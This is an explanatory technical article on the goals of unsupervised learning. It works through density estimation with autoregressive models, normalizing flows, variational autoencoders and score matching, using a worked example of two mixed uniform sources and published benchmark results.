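# The four goals of unsupervised learning: density estimation, sampling, representation and structure discovery

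## Four tasks under one name

Unsupervised learning is machine learning from data without labels. In supervised learning, every training example is a pair, such as a photograph and the word "dog", and the program learns to predict the second member from the first. We can check the result by counting mistakes on new examples. An unsupervised method gets only the photographs. One reason to do without labels is that they take time and money to produce, and another is that they carry little information. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, contrasted the rich internal structure of images, video and text with the sparseness of a one-word label. They noted that a network trained on labels is liable to ignore whatever the label does not depend on, such as the background behind the dog.

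Without labels, there is no obvious thing to predict. The conference tutorial *Deep Unsupervised Learning* calls this the field's basic challenge: "the task is undefined". In practice, researchers have pursued at least four tasks. Density estimation means learning a function that gives the probability, or probability density, of any data point. Sampling means producing new data points distributed like the observed ones. Representation learning means learning a function that maps each data point to an output that is meant to make later tasks easier. Structure discovery means recovering the factors, groups or causal relations that produced the data.

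### Data, models and the distance between them

Simeone (2018) gives the usual formal setting in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*. There are N data points, each a list of numbers drawn independently from the same unknown distribution p(x), the data distribution. The goal is to learn useful properties of p(x), and what counts as useful depends on the application. Simeone admits that this definition is "rather imprecise".

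A small example makes it easier to see how the four tasks differ. Two hidden sources, s₁ and s₂, each take values between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and neither carries any information about the other. Nobody observes them directly. The observations are two mixtures, much as two microphones in a room each pick up both of two voices:

x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The pair (s₁, s₂) fills a square of side 2 evenly. The mixing preserves areas and stands the square on its corner, so (x₁, x₂) evenly fills a diamond of area 4 whose corners lie √2 from the centre. Hence p(x) = 1/4 where |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ √2, and 0 elsewhere. The two mixtures are uncorrelated but not independent, because when x₁ is close to √2, x₂ must be close to 0. The learner sees only a long list of points (x₁, x₂).

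A model is a family of distributions p_θ(x), one for each setting of the parameters θ. The parameters may be the mean and variance of a bell curve or the millions of weights in a neural network. Fitting the model means choosing θ so that p_θ comes close to p, and the standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = the average of log [p(x)/q(x)] over points x drawn from p.

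The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is zero when the distributions p and q are equal, and positive otherwise. Xu writes in *Unsupervised Learning and generative models*, the notes to a 2021 lecture by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, that if KL(p‖q) is a small number δ, it takes about 1/δ samples to tell whether they came from p or from q.

Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence, sometimes from a finite value to infinity. This happens with two wrong models of the diamond. The first spreads its probability evenly over the smallest upright square that encloses the diamond, which has area 8, so its density is 1/8. Then KL(p‖q) is log 2, about 0.69, but KL(q‖p) is infinite because half of the model's points fall where p is zero. The second spreads its probability evenly over the largest upright square that fits inside the diamond, which has area 2, so its density is 1/2. For this model, KL(q‖p)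 is log 2 and KL(p‖q) is infinite.

The forward divergence, KL(p‖p_θ), puts the data distribution p first. Minimising it pushes the model to put some probability wherever data occur, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as mode covering. The reverse divergence, KL(p_θ‖p), is infinite when the model puts probability where data never fall. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates the contrast by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The forward fit averages over both peaks, while the reverse fit covers only one. For instance, if the peaks are equal, with unit variance and centres at −3 and 3, the best forward fit has mean 0 and variance 10, so its centre lies in a region with almost no data.

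The forward divergence has the practical advantage that it can be minimised using only a list of data points. It equals the average of log p(x) minus the average of log p_θ(x), both taken over the data distribution, and only the second average involves the model. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average log probability that the model gives to the data, which can be estimated from the list. This is the method of maximum likelihood. The reverse divergence also requires the value of p at points the model produced, which a list of data points does not supply.

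Many models also contain a latent variable, an unobserved quantity z that the model assumes to lie behind x. Such a model first draws z from a simple distribution and then draws x given z, so that

p_θ(x) = ∫ p_θ(x|z) p_θ(z) dz.

In *Week 6*, a lecture on representation learning, Huszár gives several reasons for building models this way. One is that z can stand for real features of a scene, such as the properties and locations of objects. Another, purely technical reason is that two simple ingredients under the integral can produce a very complicated p_θ(x). The posterior p_θ(z|x) goes from an observation back to the latent values that might have produced it. In the diamond example, the two sources would be a natural choice of z. But the model only assumes z, and a good fit to x does not guarantee that z equals (s₁, s₂).

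### What each goal returns, and how to test it

Density estimation fits a function p_θ that assigns a probability or density to any x, including unseen points. Simeone lists data compression and outlier detection among its uses. Researchers evaluate the fit by averaging log p_θ(x) over data not used to fit the model. For images, they usually report the negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel. For text, they report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

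Keeping the test data separate is important in density estimation. Hochreiter and Mozer (2000) observe in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood and Density Estimation* that if a model can take any form, the maximum likelihood solution produces only the training points, all with equal probability. Xu points out that this useless model scores better on the training set than the true distribution does. For the diamond, density estimation means finding the function that equals 1/4 inside and 0 outside. No model can have an average log-likelihood above log(1/4), about −1.39, over a long run of fresh points.

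Sampling returns a new x. A sampler turns random numbers into a data point and doesn't have to compute how probable that point was. *Generative Models*, a set of University of Washington course slides, lists easy sampling and efficient evaluation of probabilities as separate desirable properties of a model. For the diamond, the task is to produce new points that fall evenly over the whole shape, including the corners, without copying points from the list.

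In theory, the total variation distance tests a sampler exactly. It considers every possible yes-or-no question about a point, compares how often the answer is yes for real and generated points, and takes the largest gap. Nobody can check every question for a generator of photographs, so researchers use substitutes. The most common, according to Xu, is to print a few generated pictures and let readers judge, but a model that memorised good photographs would pass this test. Another is the inception score, which uses an existing image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are. Xu recounts a 2019 experiment by Ravuri and Vinyals, who trained a new classifier on the output of a generator with a good inception score. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet collection fell from 74% to as low as 5%, and by at least 30 points even in the best case. A good inception score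 is therefore weak evidence that the samples follow the data distribution.

A representation is a function that computes a feature vector, a list of numbers, from x. To test it, someone trains a predictor for a later task on the features and measures how well the predictor does. Huszár suggests looking at how few labelled examples the predictor needs and whether a linear predictor, which only adds up weighted features, is enough. Arora and Risteski (2017) describe a representation as a map from a low-level description to a high-level one, which must be many-to-one because very different images may deserve the same or nearly the same high-level description. A representation therefore has to discard some detail, and the later task determines which detail it can discard.

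That dependence leaves the goal partly undefined. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, object that the test is meaningful only when there is a clearly defined task, and that different tasks may favour different representations. In the diamond example, the request is incomplete without a task. A single number that rises with s₁ is enough to tell whether s₁ is positive, but not how far the point lies from the centre.

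Structure discovery aims to recover the true hidden factors behind the data. In clustering, the factor is a group. Simeone's example is documents whose unobserved labels are their topics. In independent component analysis (ICA), the factors are independent sources, and the data are unknown mixtures of them, as in the diamond example. A method succeeds if the factors it finds match the true ones, but these are rarely known for real data. Researchers can test this properly on simulated data, where they made the sources themselves. Otherwise, they rely on indirect signs and on proofs that a method must succeed if certain assumptions hold.

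For the diamond, a successful method would return s₁ and s₂ for every observed point, though the data would not determine their order, scale or signs. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this is true of linear mixtures in general. A reader who has the mixing formulas can invert them with a line of algebra, but the learner has only the points. It can recover the sources only if the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values always give different data distributions.

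### How researchers have divided the field

Hyvärinen's lecture slides, *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, list the same four goals: modeling the data distribution accurately, sampling from it, finding useful features for supervised learning, and revealing underlying structure. He calls the goals "orthogonal, even contradictory" and insists that research in the field must specify which one it pursues. Other researchers divide the goals differently, and they disagree mostly about whether sampling and structure should count as separate goals.

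The oldest of these divisions, by Hochreiter and Mozer, sorts methods into generative models and recoding models. They saw both as ways of adjusting a function's weights so that the distribution of its outputs matches a target distribution. In a generative model, the inputs come from a fixed distribution and the target is the distribution of the observations. Mixtures of Gaussians, which add up several bell curves, are one example. In a recoding model, the observations are the inputs and the target describes the desired code. Their main example is ICA, where the target is statistically independent outputs. The two classes therefore differ in whether the function maps to the observations or from them, and both can use the same error measure.

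Huszár also has two headings, a model of the data distribution and a representation. He puts sampling under the first, as one use of the model alongside compression and data reconstruction. But his examples of distribution models include generative adversarial networks, which use a neural network to turn random noise into images and provide no formula for the probability of the result. Such a network can sample well without providing a density estimate, which is a good reason to keep the two goals apart.

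Structure discovery is harder to place because it can overlap with representation learning. In 2017, Arora and Risteski divided the field into three tasks: learning a distribution, understanding latent structure, and learning features. They regarded understanding structure as often a special case of learning features, because the user is typically a scientist looking for properties of the data, which can often be phrased as classification questions. Slides by Hinton, Welling and colleagues similarly propose discovering causal structure as a goal for unsupervised learning, partly because they consider it better to associate responses with hidden causes than with raw data.

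Both arguments give a reason to expect true factors to make good features, but not the converse. In the diamond, distance from the centre is an excellent feature for some tasks, but it is neither of the two sources. The goals also have different tests, because a representation can succeed on every later task anyone tries without matching anything in the process that produced the data.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. In slides for a Toronto course, Guerzhoy and Zhang use "learn the structure in the data" as the heading for the whole field, and list density estimation, feature extraction and the generation of realistic fake data under it. Simeone counts five tasks because he treats clustering, dimensionality reduction and feature extraction as separate tasks.

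Barak's lecture also lists four tasks. Three of them, probability estimation, generation and encoding, correspond respectively to density estimation, sampling and representation. The fourth is prediction, for example of the second half of a data point from the first half, or more generally sampling from p(x) given the value of some function of x. The lecture does not list structure discovery separately.

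Unlike the other lists, Barak's comes with a hope, which Xu's notes call a "dream", that one pair of functions could accomplish everything. An encoder E maps each data point x to a latent code z, and a decoder D maps the code back to x. If the codes of real data follow a simple distribution, such as the standard bell curve in several dimensions, one can sample by drawing z from that distribution and outputting D(z). If D also exactly inverts E, the density of x is the density of its code E(x), corrected for how much the encoder stretches or shrinks space near x. If directions in the space of codes also match meaningful attributes, then E(x) is a good representation, and fixing an attribute while drawing the rest at random solves the prediction task. For the diamond, such an invertible pair would give both the density and samples, but its codes could still be some scrambled function of s₁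 and s₂.

The simplest way to build such a pair is to make the code short and train E and D so that D(E(x)) is close to x. According to the notes, this yields something like JPEG, the standard format for compressing photographs. A JPEG file reconstructs its image well, but nobody would read the picture's content from its bits, and decoding random bits does not give a realistic photograph. The lecture then covers models that impose further conditions on the code, followed by a section headed "Giving up on the dream". No single system at that time solved all four problems for images or for language. The section describes training for each goal separately instead, with adversarial networks for generation and, for representation, self-supervised learning, which creates prediction tasks from the unlabelled data.

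## Density estimation by likelihood: autoregressive models, flows and variational autoencoders

Maximum likelihood requires a density that we can compute and that integrates to one over all possible data points. If a neural network outputs a positive number for each image, we have to divide those numbers by their total over all possible images to get a density. We can't compute this total, called the normalizing constant. Autoregressive models, normalizing flows and variational autoencoders avoid the problem by building the density from pieces that already integrate to one.

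### Likelihood as code length

Likelihood also measures how well a model compresses data. Suppose a source emits four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A sender who knows these probabilities can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, which average 1.75 bits per symbol. The length of each codeword is −log₂ of the symbol's probability. A sender who wrongly assumes all four symbols are equally likely uses 2 bits for each. The extra quarter of a bit per symbol is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the sender's model, measured in bits.

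The same holds for any data distribution p and model q:

average of −log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), with x drawn from p.

The left side is the average code length when the sender builds the code from q. The entropy H(p) is the average of −log₂ p(x), and no lossless code can have a shorter average length. The maximum likelihood fit minimises the KL divergence, so it also gives the shortest code.

The sender has to round continuous data before encoding it. If we round the points of the diamond to a grid with cells 0.01 wide, nearly every occupied cell has probability 1/4 × 0.0001, so a point takes about 15.3 bits. A sender who instead uses the density of the upright square that encloses the diamond, which is 1/8, needs 16.3 bits. The extra bit is the divergence between the two densities, log 2.

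Unlike for the diamond, nobody knows H(p) for photographs. Scores on held-out images still rank models, and the difference between two scores is the difference between the models' KL divergences, but without H(p) a score doesn't show how far a model is from the data distribution. Guaranteeing closeness takes a lot of data. Ashtiani and Mehrabian (2018) show in *Some Techniques in Density Estimation* that learning a single bell curve in d dimensions to within an L₁ distance ε (twice the total variation distance) takes on the order of d²/ε² data points, up to logarithmic factors. Photographs are much more complicated than a bell curve, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 12,288, so d² is about 150 million, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images.

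### Why integer pixels need noise

Image files usually store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, but many models define a density over real numbers. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, explain why this mismatch can make the likelihood meaningless. For example, a model of one colour value could put a narrow box of width w on each of the 256 integers, with all boxes equally likely. Its density at each integer is then 1/(256w). If w is one millionth, the density is about 3,900 and the apparent code length is −11.9 bits. Making w smaller improves the score without limit, even on test data, although the model contains no information about which values are common.

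The remedy is to add noise u, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, to every colour value before fitting the density. Researchers call this uniform dequantisation. It works because a density q over real numbers also defines a probability for each integer image x. This probability, Q(x), is the integral of q over the cell of side 1 that begins at x, or equivalently the average of q(x + u) over the noise. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

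average of log q(x + u) ≤ average of log Q(x).

The left side is the score on noisy data, and the right side is the log-likelihood of a proper distribution over integer images, which cannot exceed a finite limit. Raising the noisy score therefore raises a lower bound on that log-likelihood. The narrow boxes no longer help, because most noisy points fall between them, where the density is zero.

Dequantisation also lets us compare continuous models with models that predict integers directly. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu point out in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) that a distribution over integers becomes a density with the same log-likelihood if we spread each integer's probability evenly across its cell. They interpret the negative log-likelihood, measured in bits per colour value, as the number of bits a compression scheme would need for each value, apart from a small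 overhead. Papers usually report this figure as bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values scores 8.

*StAD* (2026), which speeds up likelihood calculations for diffusion models, still follows this convention. It adds uniform noise and then corrects the result by 7 bits, because it rescales colour values to the range from −1 to 1. This rescaling makes each cell 1/128 wide and the density 128 (2⁷) times as high.

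With uniform noise, the noisy score understates log Q(x) unless q is flat within each cell. A flow called Flow++ reduces this gap by learning the shape of the noise. Another approach is to fit a distribution over the integers instead of a density. *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* (2026) reports 3.02 bits per dimension with this approach on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Distributions that respected the order of the integers did substantially better than one that treated them as unrelated categories.

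### Autoregressive models

The chain rule of probability splits any distribution over D numbers into distributions over one number at a time:

p(x₁, …, x_D) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) ⋯ p(x_D|x₁, …, x_{D−1}).

This factorisation is exact. An autoregressive model uses a neural network to compute each factor from the values that come before it. Normalising a distribution over one number is easy. For a colour value, the network outputs 256 positive numbers and divides each by their sum.

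The diamond needs only two factors. For a given x₁, the diamond contains the values of x₂ from −(√2 − |x₁|) to √2 − |x₁|, an interval of length 2(√2 − |x₁|). Integrating the density of 1/4 over this interval gives

p(x₁) = (√2 − |x₁|)/2,

which has the shape of a tent with its peak at zero. Given x₁, every x₂ in the interval is equally likely, so

p(x₂|x₁) = 1/[2(√2 − |x₁|)].

The product is 1/4 everywhere inside the diamond. At x₁ = 1, for example, the factors are about 0.207 and 1.207.

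This model fits perfectly, with zero KL divergence from the data and an average log-likelihood of log(1/4), the highest possible value. Starting with x₂ instead of x₁ would give the same density from a mirror-image description. Yet the model consists only of a tent and an interval whose length changes, which shows that a density estimate can be perfect without representing the hidden sources s₁ and s₂.

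Training is efficient because the whole image is available, so a network with masks that hide later values from each prediction can compute all the factors in parallel. Sampling is slow because the model has to draw each value before it can compute the distribution of the next. Drawing a 64 by 64 pixel colour image one value at a time takes 12,288 steps.

In *Density Estimation Using Real NVP*, Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) name slow sampling and the lack of a natural latent representation as drawbacks of autoregressive models. They add that the order of the variables is often arbitrary but can be critical to training. Text already has an order, and large language models use the autoregressive factorisation over tokens. Many researchers treat the resulting loss as a measure of general ability.

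### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from a simple density p_Z, usually the standard bell curve in D dimensions, and reshapes it with an invertible function. Let z = f(x) be the code of the data point x. In one dimension, f maps a short interval of width dx around x to an interval of width |f′(x)| dx around f(x). Since f only moves points, both intervals contain the same probability:

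p(x) dx = p_Z(f(x)) |f′(x)| dx.

Dividing by dx gives the density of x. In D dimensions, the Jacobian matrix J(x), whose entries are the partial derivatives ∂f_i/∂x_j, takes the place of the single derivative. A tiny box around x becomes a tiny slanted box around f(x), and its volume changes by a factor of |det J(x)|, the absolute value of the determinant. Taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

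log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

The density integrates to one because f moves probability around without changing the total. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, explain the roles of the two terms when p_Z is a bell curve. The first term rewards codes close to the origin. Maximising it alone would send every data point to the same code, and the determinant term prevents this by penalising functions that squeeze different points together.

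The autoregressive solution for the diamond is an example of a flow. Let u₁ be the probability that the first coordinate is below x₁, and let u₂ be the fraction of the second coordinate's interval, given x₁, that lies below x₂. The pair (u₁, u₂) is uniform on the unit square, so the simple density is 1. The derivative of u₁ with respect to x₁ is (√2 − |x₁|)/2, and the derivative of u₂ with respect to x₂ is 1/[2(√2 − |x₁|)]. Because u₁ does not depend on x₂, the Jacobian determinant is the product of these two derivatives, which is again 1/4. The codes u₁ and u₂ are independent, but they are not the sources.

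That zero saves a great deal of computation in higher dimensions. Computing the determinant of a general D × D matrix by the standard method takes on the order of D³ operations, or almost two trillion for one small colour image. If the matrix is triangular, meaning that all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero, it takes only D multiplications. Flow designers therefore look for functions that have a triangular Jacobian and are easy to invert.

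In *NICE* (2014), Dinh, Krueger and Bengio introduced the coupling layer, which has both properties. It splits x into two parts, a and b, leaves a alone, and shifts b by an amount that depends on a:

a′ = a and b′ = b + m(a).

To invert the layer, one computes m(a) from the unchanged part and subtracts it. This doesn't require inverting m, so m can be any neural network. The determinant is exactly 1. Because each layer leaves part of its input unchanged, the two parts swap roles from layer to layer, and it takes at least three layers for every dimension to influence every other.

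A determinant of 1 means that the layer never changes volumes, which limits the densities it can produce. Real NVP, the model of Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, removes this restriction by also scaling b:

b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a).

Here s and t are neural networks, and the log determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Suppose a = 1 and b = 2, and the networks give a scale of 3 and a shift of 4. Then b′ = 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, the inverse recovers b = (10 − 4)/3 = 2, and the determinant is 3. Stacking layers multiplies their determinants, so the log determinants add.

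With coupling layers, computing a density and drawing a sample are both exact and take the same amount of computation. But the code must have as many numbers as the data point, and every layer must be invertible, with a Jacobian determinant that is easy to compute. These restrictions hurt the fit in early tests. Real NVP scored 3.49 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, worse than the 3.00 scored by PixelRNN, the autoregressive model from *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*. Zhai and colleagues blame the "carefully wired and restrictive architectures" of coupling flows for the difficulty of scaling them up.

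### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder is a latent-variable model whose decoder need not be invertible. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) calls p(z) the prior and p_θ(x|z) the decoder. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution. The decoder can be almost any neural network, and z can be much shorter than x. The likelihood is hard to compute because it is an integral over z, which has no formula when the decoder is a neural network. Estimating the integral with random draws from the prior works badly because almost no values of z decode to any given photograph.

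Kingma and Welling add a second network, the encoder, which takes x and outputs a distribution q_φ(z|x) over the codes that might have produced it, typically as a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate. This distribution approximates the posterior p_θ(z|x), which is as hard to compute as the likelihood.

The encoder makes it possible to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood. By the definition of conditional probability, p_θ(x) = p_θ(x, z)/p_θ(z|x) for every z that could have produced x. Taking logarithms and averaging over codes drawn from the encoder, an average written E_q, gives

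log p_θ(x) = E_q[log p_θ(x, z) − log p_θ(z|x)].

The left side does not change, because it does not involve z. Next, we subtract log q_φ(z|x) inside the average, add it back, and group the terms:

log p_θ(x) = E_q[log p_θ(x, z) − log q_φ(z|x)] + E_q[log q_φ(z|x) − log p_θ(z|x)].

The last average is KL(q_φ(z|x)‖p_θ(z|x)), which is never negative. The other average is therefore at most log p_θ(x), and it is known as the evidence lower bound. Replacing p_θ(x, z) with p_θ(x|z) p(z) puts it in a form that we can compute:

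bound = E_q[log p_θ(x|z)] − KL(q_φ(z|x)‖p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from codes sampled from the encoder's distribution. The second penalises that distribution the more it differs from the prior. This penalty matters for sampling because the decoder generates a new image from a code drawn from the prior, so it must have been trained on similar codes.

The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. In a simple model, z follows a standard normal distribution and x equals z plus normal noise of variance 1. For x = 2, the log-likelihood is −2.27, and the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2. An encoder that outputs this posterior gives a bound of −2.27. If it outputs the right mean but a variance of 1, the bound falls to −2.42. The model of x is the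 same in both cases, so the drop of 0.15 comes entirely from the encoder.

To train both networks together, Kingma and Welling needed the gradient of the bound with respect to the encoder's parameters, even though the codes are drawn at random. The obvious estimator of this gradient is too noisy to be practical. They write each code as z = μ + σε, where μ and σ are the encoder's outputs and ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient can pass through μ and σ in the usual way. In their experiments, one draw per data point was enough with batches of 100 points.

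A variational autoencoder samples quickly, with one draw from the prior and one pass through the decoder, and it places few restrictions on either network. However, it provides a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead of the exact value, so a published score is normally an upper limit on the model's code length, and the true figure may be lower. This also affects training, because the bound can rise either when the model fits the data better or when its posterior becomes easier for the encoder to match. A good bound also doesn't determine what the latent variables represent, because a powerful decoder may ignore them and different choices of latents can produce the same p_θ(x).

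### The return of flows in 2025 and 2026

According to the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 with the success of transformer-based image generators and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The survey credits the revival of flows to TarFlow, which Zhai and colleagues at Apple introduced.

TarFlow combines a flow with an autoregressive model. It cuts an image into small patches and converts each number x_i in a patch to

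z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i,

where a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, computes μ_i and σ_i from the earlier patches. The Jacobian is triangular, and its log determinant is minus the sum of the log σ_i. No coupling layers are necessary, and the transformer can have any depth and width. A block of this kind processes all patches in parallel during training but has to generate them in sequence. TarFlow stacks several blocks and reverses the order of the patches from one block to the next.

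The model needs more than one block because, under a single block, each value follows a bell curve given the earlier patches. A single block therefore cannot reproduce even the flat distribution of x₂ given x₁ in the diamond. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *STARFlow* that a second block turns these bell curves into mixtures of infinitely many bell curves for every coordinate except the last. With three or more blocks, the model can approximate any continuous density. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, a one-block model failed to fit the data, while a two-block model performed reasonably.

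Zhai and colleagues measured TarFlow's likelihood on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the standard benchmark, and compared it with published results. A selection of the results appears below.

| Model | Year | Type | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN | 2016 | Autoregressive | 3.83 |
| Glow | 2018 | Coupling flow | 3.81 |
| Flow++ | 2019 | Coupling flow | 3.69 |
| Very Deep VAE | 2021 | Variational autoencoder | 3.52 |
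| Routing Transformer | 2021 | Autoregressive | 3.43 |
| Variational diffusion model | 2021 | Diffusion | 3.40 |
| Neural flow diffusion model | 2024 | Diffusion | 3.20 |
| TarFlow | 2024 | Autoregressive flow | 2.99 |

At 2.99 bits per dimension, an ideal code based on TarFlow would store one of these pictures in about 4,600 bytes, compared with 12,288 bytes uncompressed. The improvement of 0.21 bits per dimension over the previous best result would save about 320 bytes per picture. It also suggests that older flows scored poorly because of their architectures rather than the change-of-variables approach.

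Diffusion models trained for likelihood have since achieved competitive scores. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at three resolutions. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) also reports the best ImageNet likelihoods under directly comparable settings. Its model was trained for about 300,000 iterations, compared with millions in earlier work.

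Zhai and colleagues used different TarFlow models for the 2.99 score and the published pictures. When they trained with uniform dequantisation noise, sampling had constant numerical problems and produced no sensible images. To get good pictures, they had to use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, over twenty times that of the dequantisation noise. The model then learns the density of noisy images and generates noisy images, so they added a cleaning step that moves each generated image along the gradient of the model's log density, towards more probable images.

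Zhai and colleagues judged the pictures by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses an existing image classifier to compare the statistics of real and generated images. Lower values are better. TarFlow reached 2.66 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, against 1.55 for a strong diffusion model. They also found that, across model sizes, a lower training loss went with a lower FID. Likelihood was therefore a useful guide to sample quality within one model family, but it is not a reliable guide when comparing models trained with different noise or objectives. For example, the cascaded diffusion models had an FID of about 6.3 on CIFAR-10 with settings chosen for likelihood. Settings chosen for sample quality lowered the FID to about 2.4 but raised the code length to about 10 bits per dimension, more than the 8 bits needed to store each raw value.

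STARFlow, Gu and colleagues' successor to TarFlow, works on larger pictures by applying the flow to the codes of a pretrained autoencoder, which shrinks 256 by 256 pixels to a 32 by 32 grid. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, its FID was 2.40, compared with 5.56 for a TarFlow of similar size trained on pixels. At 512 by 512, it scored 3.00, while the best diffusion model in the comparison scored 1.25. The largest version has 3.8 billion parameters and generates pictures from text.

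Gu and colleagues describe the training as exact maximum likelihood, which is true of the flow but not of the whole system. The flow gives an exact density for noisy autoencoder codes, so it has the same role as the prior in a variational autoencoder. For pixels, their stated objective is an evidence lower bound with a frozen encoder. In practice, they train the decoder with a loss that includes perceptual and adversarial terms, which are not log-likelihoods. STARFlow therefore has no bits-per-dimension score comparable to TarFlow's 2.99, and its main results are FID scores.

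Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* that a flow trained with little noise produces rich textures but poor overall structure, while one trained with a lot of noise gets the structure right but blurs the details. Their model, iTARFlow, trains on a range of noise levels. To generate a picture, it first produces a very noisy one and then cleans it in several steps, much as a diffusion model does. The training objective is still likelihood, now of noisy images. The FID fell to 1.68 at 64 by 64 pixels and, for flows that work directly on pixels, to 3.32 at 256 by 256. The best pixel-based diffusion model in their comparison scored 1.38 at the larger size.

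Some of iTARFlow's images have entirely black backgrounds, and others are blurry, usually with a distortion in the bottom right corner. The model generates that corner first. Chen and colleagues suspect that the first patch often turns out badly because it has no earlier patches to depend on, and that the error spreads to later patches.

Researchers have extended flows to video with STARFlow-V and to combined text and image generation with STARFlow2, both cited in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026). But *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still lists numerical instability and architectural constraints as obstacles to scaling flows, and credits diffusion and flow matching, a related method, with state-of-the-art sample fidelity.

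## Density estimation without the normalising constant: score matching and noise-contrastive estimation

Autoregressive models and flows obtain a density by restricting what the network can compute. An energy-based model, also called an unnormalised model, has no such restriction. Any network may compute a number f_θ(x), and the exponential makes it positive: q_θ(x) = exp(f_θ(x)). The density is then

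p_θ(x) = q_θ(x)/Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ q_θ(x) dx.

The normalising constant Z(θ) is the same for every x, but it changes whenever training changes θ. A few functions, such as the bell curve, have a formula for it. For a general network, we would have to add up q_θ over a grid to estimate it. With ten points per axis, the grid has 100 points in two dimensions and 10¹²²⁸⁸ for a 64 by 64 pixel colour image.

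Maximum likelihood needs Z, because without it adding a constant to f_θ would improve the fit without limit. The gradient of log Z with respect to θ equals the average gradient of f_θ over points drawn from the model, but drawing them usually takes a long random simulation (Markov chain Monte Carlo). Contrastive divergence, which Hinton proposed in 2002, stops the simulation after a few steps. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, objects that this shortcut generally gives a biased answer even with unlimited data.

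### Score matching

Hyvärinen's alternative is to fit the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the data point. Since log p_θ(x) = f_θ(x) − log Z(θ) and log Z(θ) does not depend on x, the score of the model is just the gradient of f_θ. In one dimension, let ψ(x) = f_θ′(x) be the model's score. Score matching minimises half the average squared distance between this and the score of the data distribution:

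J(θ) = ½ · average of [ψ(x) − (log p)′(x)]², with x drawn from p.

This looks useless at first, because nobody knows (log p)′. Expanding the square gives three terms. The term ½ψ² involves only the model, and the term ½[(log p)′]² does not depend on θ, so we can ignore it. That leaves the average of −ψ · (log p)′. Because (log p)′ = p′/p, the density cancels and the average becomes −∫ ψ(x) p′(x) dx. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to ψ:

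−∫ ψ(x) p′(x) dx = −[ψ(x) p(x)] + ∫ ψ′(x) p(x) dx,

where the square bracket stands for the value at +∞ minus the value at −∞. The boundary condition is that p(x)ψ(x) goes to zero as x goes to infinity in either direction, which makes the bracket vanish. The result is

J(θ) = average of [½ψ(x)² + ψ′(x)] + a constant.

We can estimate this average from data points. In several dimensions, the formula sums the same two terms over all coordinates.

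For a bell curve centred at zero, f_θ(x) = −θx²/2, so ψ(x) = −θx and ψ′(x) = −θ. The objective is

J(θ) = θ²E[x²]/2 − θ + a constant,

where E[x²] is the average of x². Setting the derivative θE[x²] − 1 to zero gives θ = 1/E[x²]. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer, although it needs the normalised log density, ½ log θ − θx²/2 plus a constant. Hyvärinen shows that the two methods agree exactly for bell curves in any number of dimensions and for any sample. The example also shows how the objective replaces Z. The term θ²E[x²]/2 alone would favour θ = 0, a completely flat function, and the term −θ counteracts this by rewarding a sharp peak at the data.

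Hyvärinen proved that if the model can match the data distribution, is positive everywhere and has only one parameter setting for each distribution, then J is zero only at the true parameters. The estimate therefore approaches the true parameters as the amount of data grows, provided the optimiser finds the global minimum. In simulations with four mixed sources and between 500 and 16,000 data points, score matching had slightly larger errors than maximum likelihood. When he deliberately gave the model the wrong source distribution, score matching did slightly better than maximum likelihood.

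The diamond from the opening section violates these conditions. Its density is flat inside, so its score is zero at every data point. The density of the upright square that encloses it is also flat, so the distance between the two scores is zero, although the KL divergence is log 2. All the information that distinguishes the diamond from the square is at the edge, where the density jumps and has no derivative.

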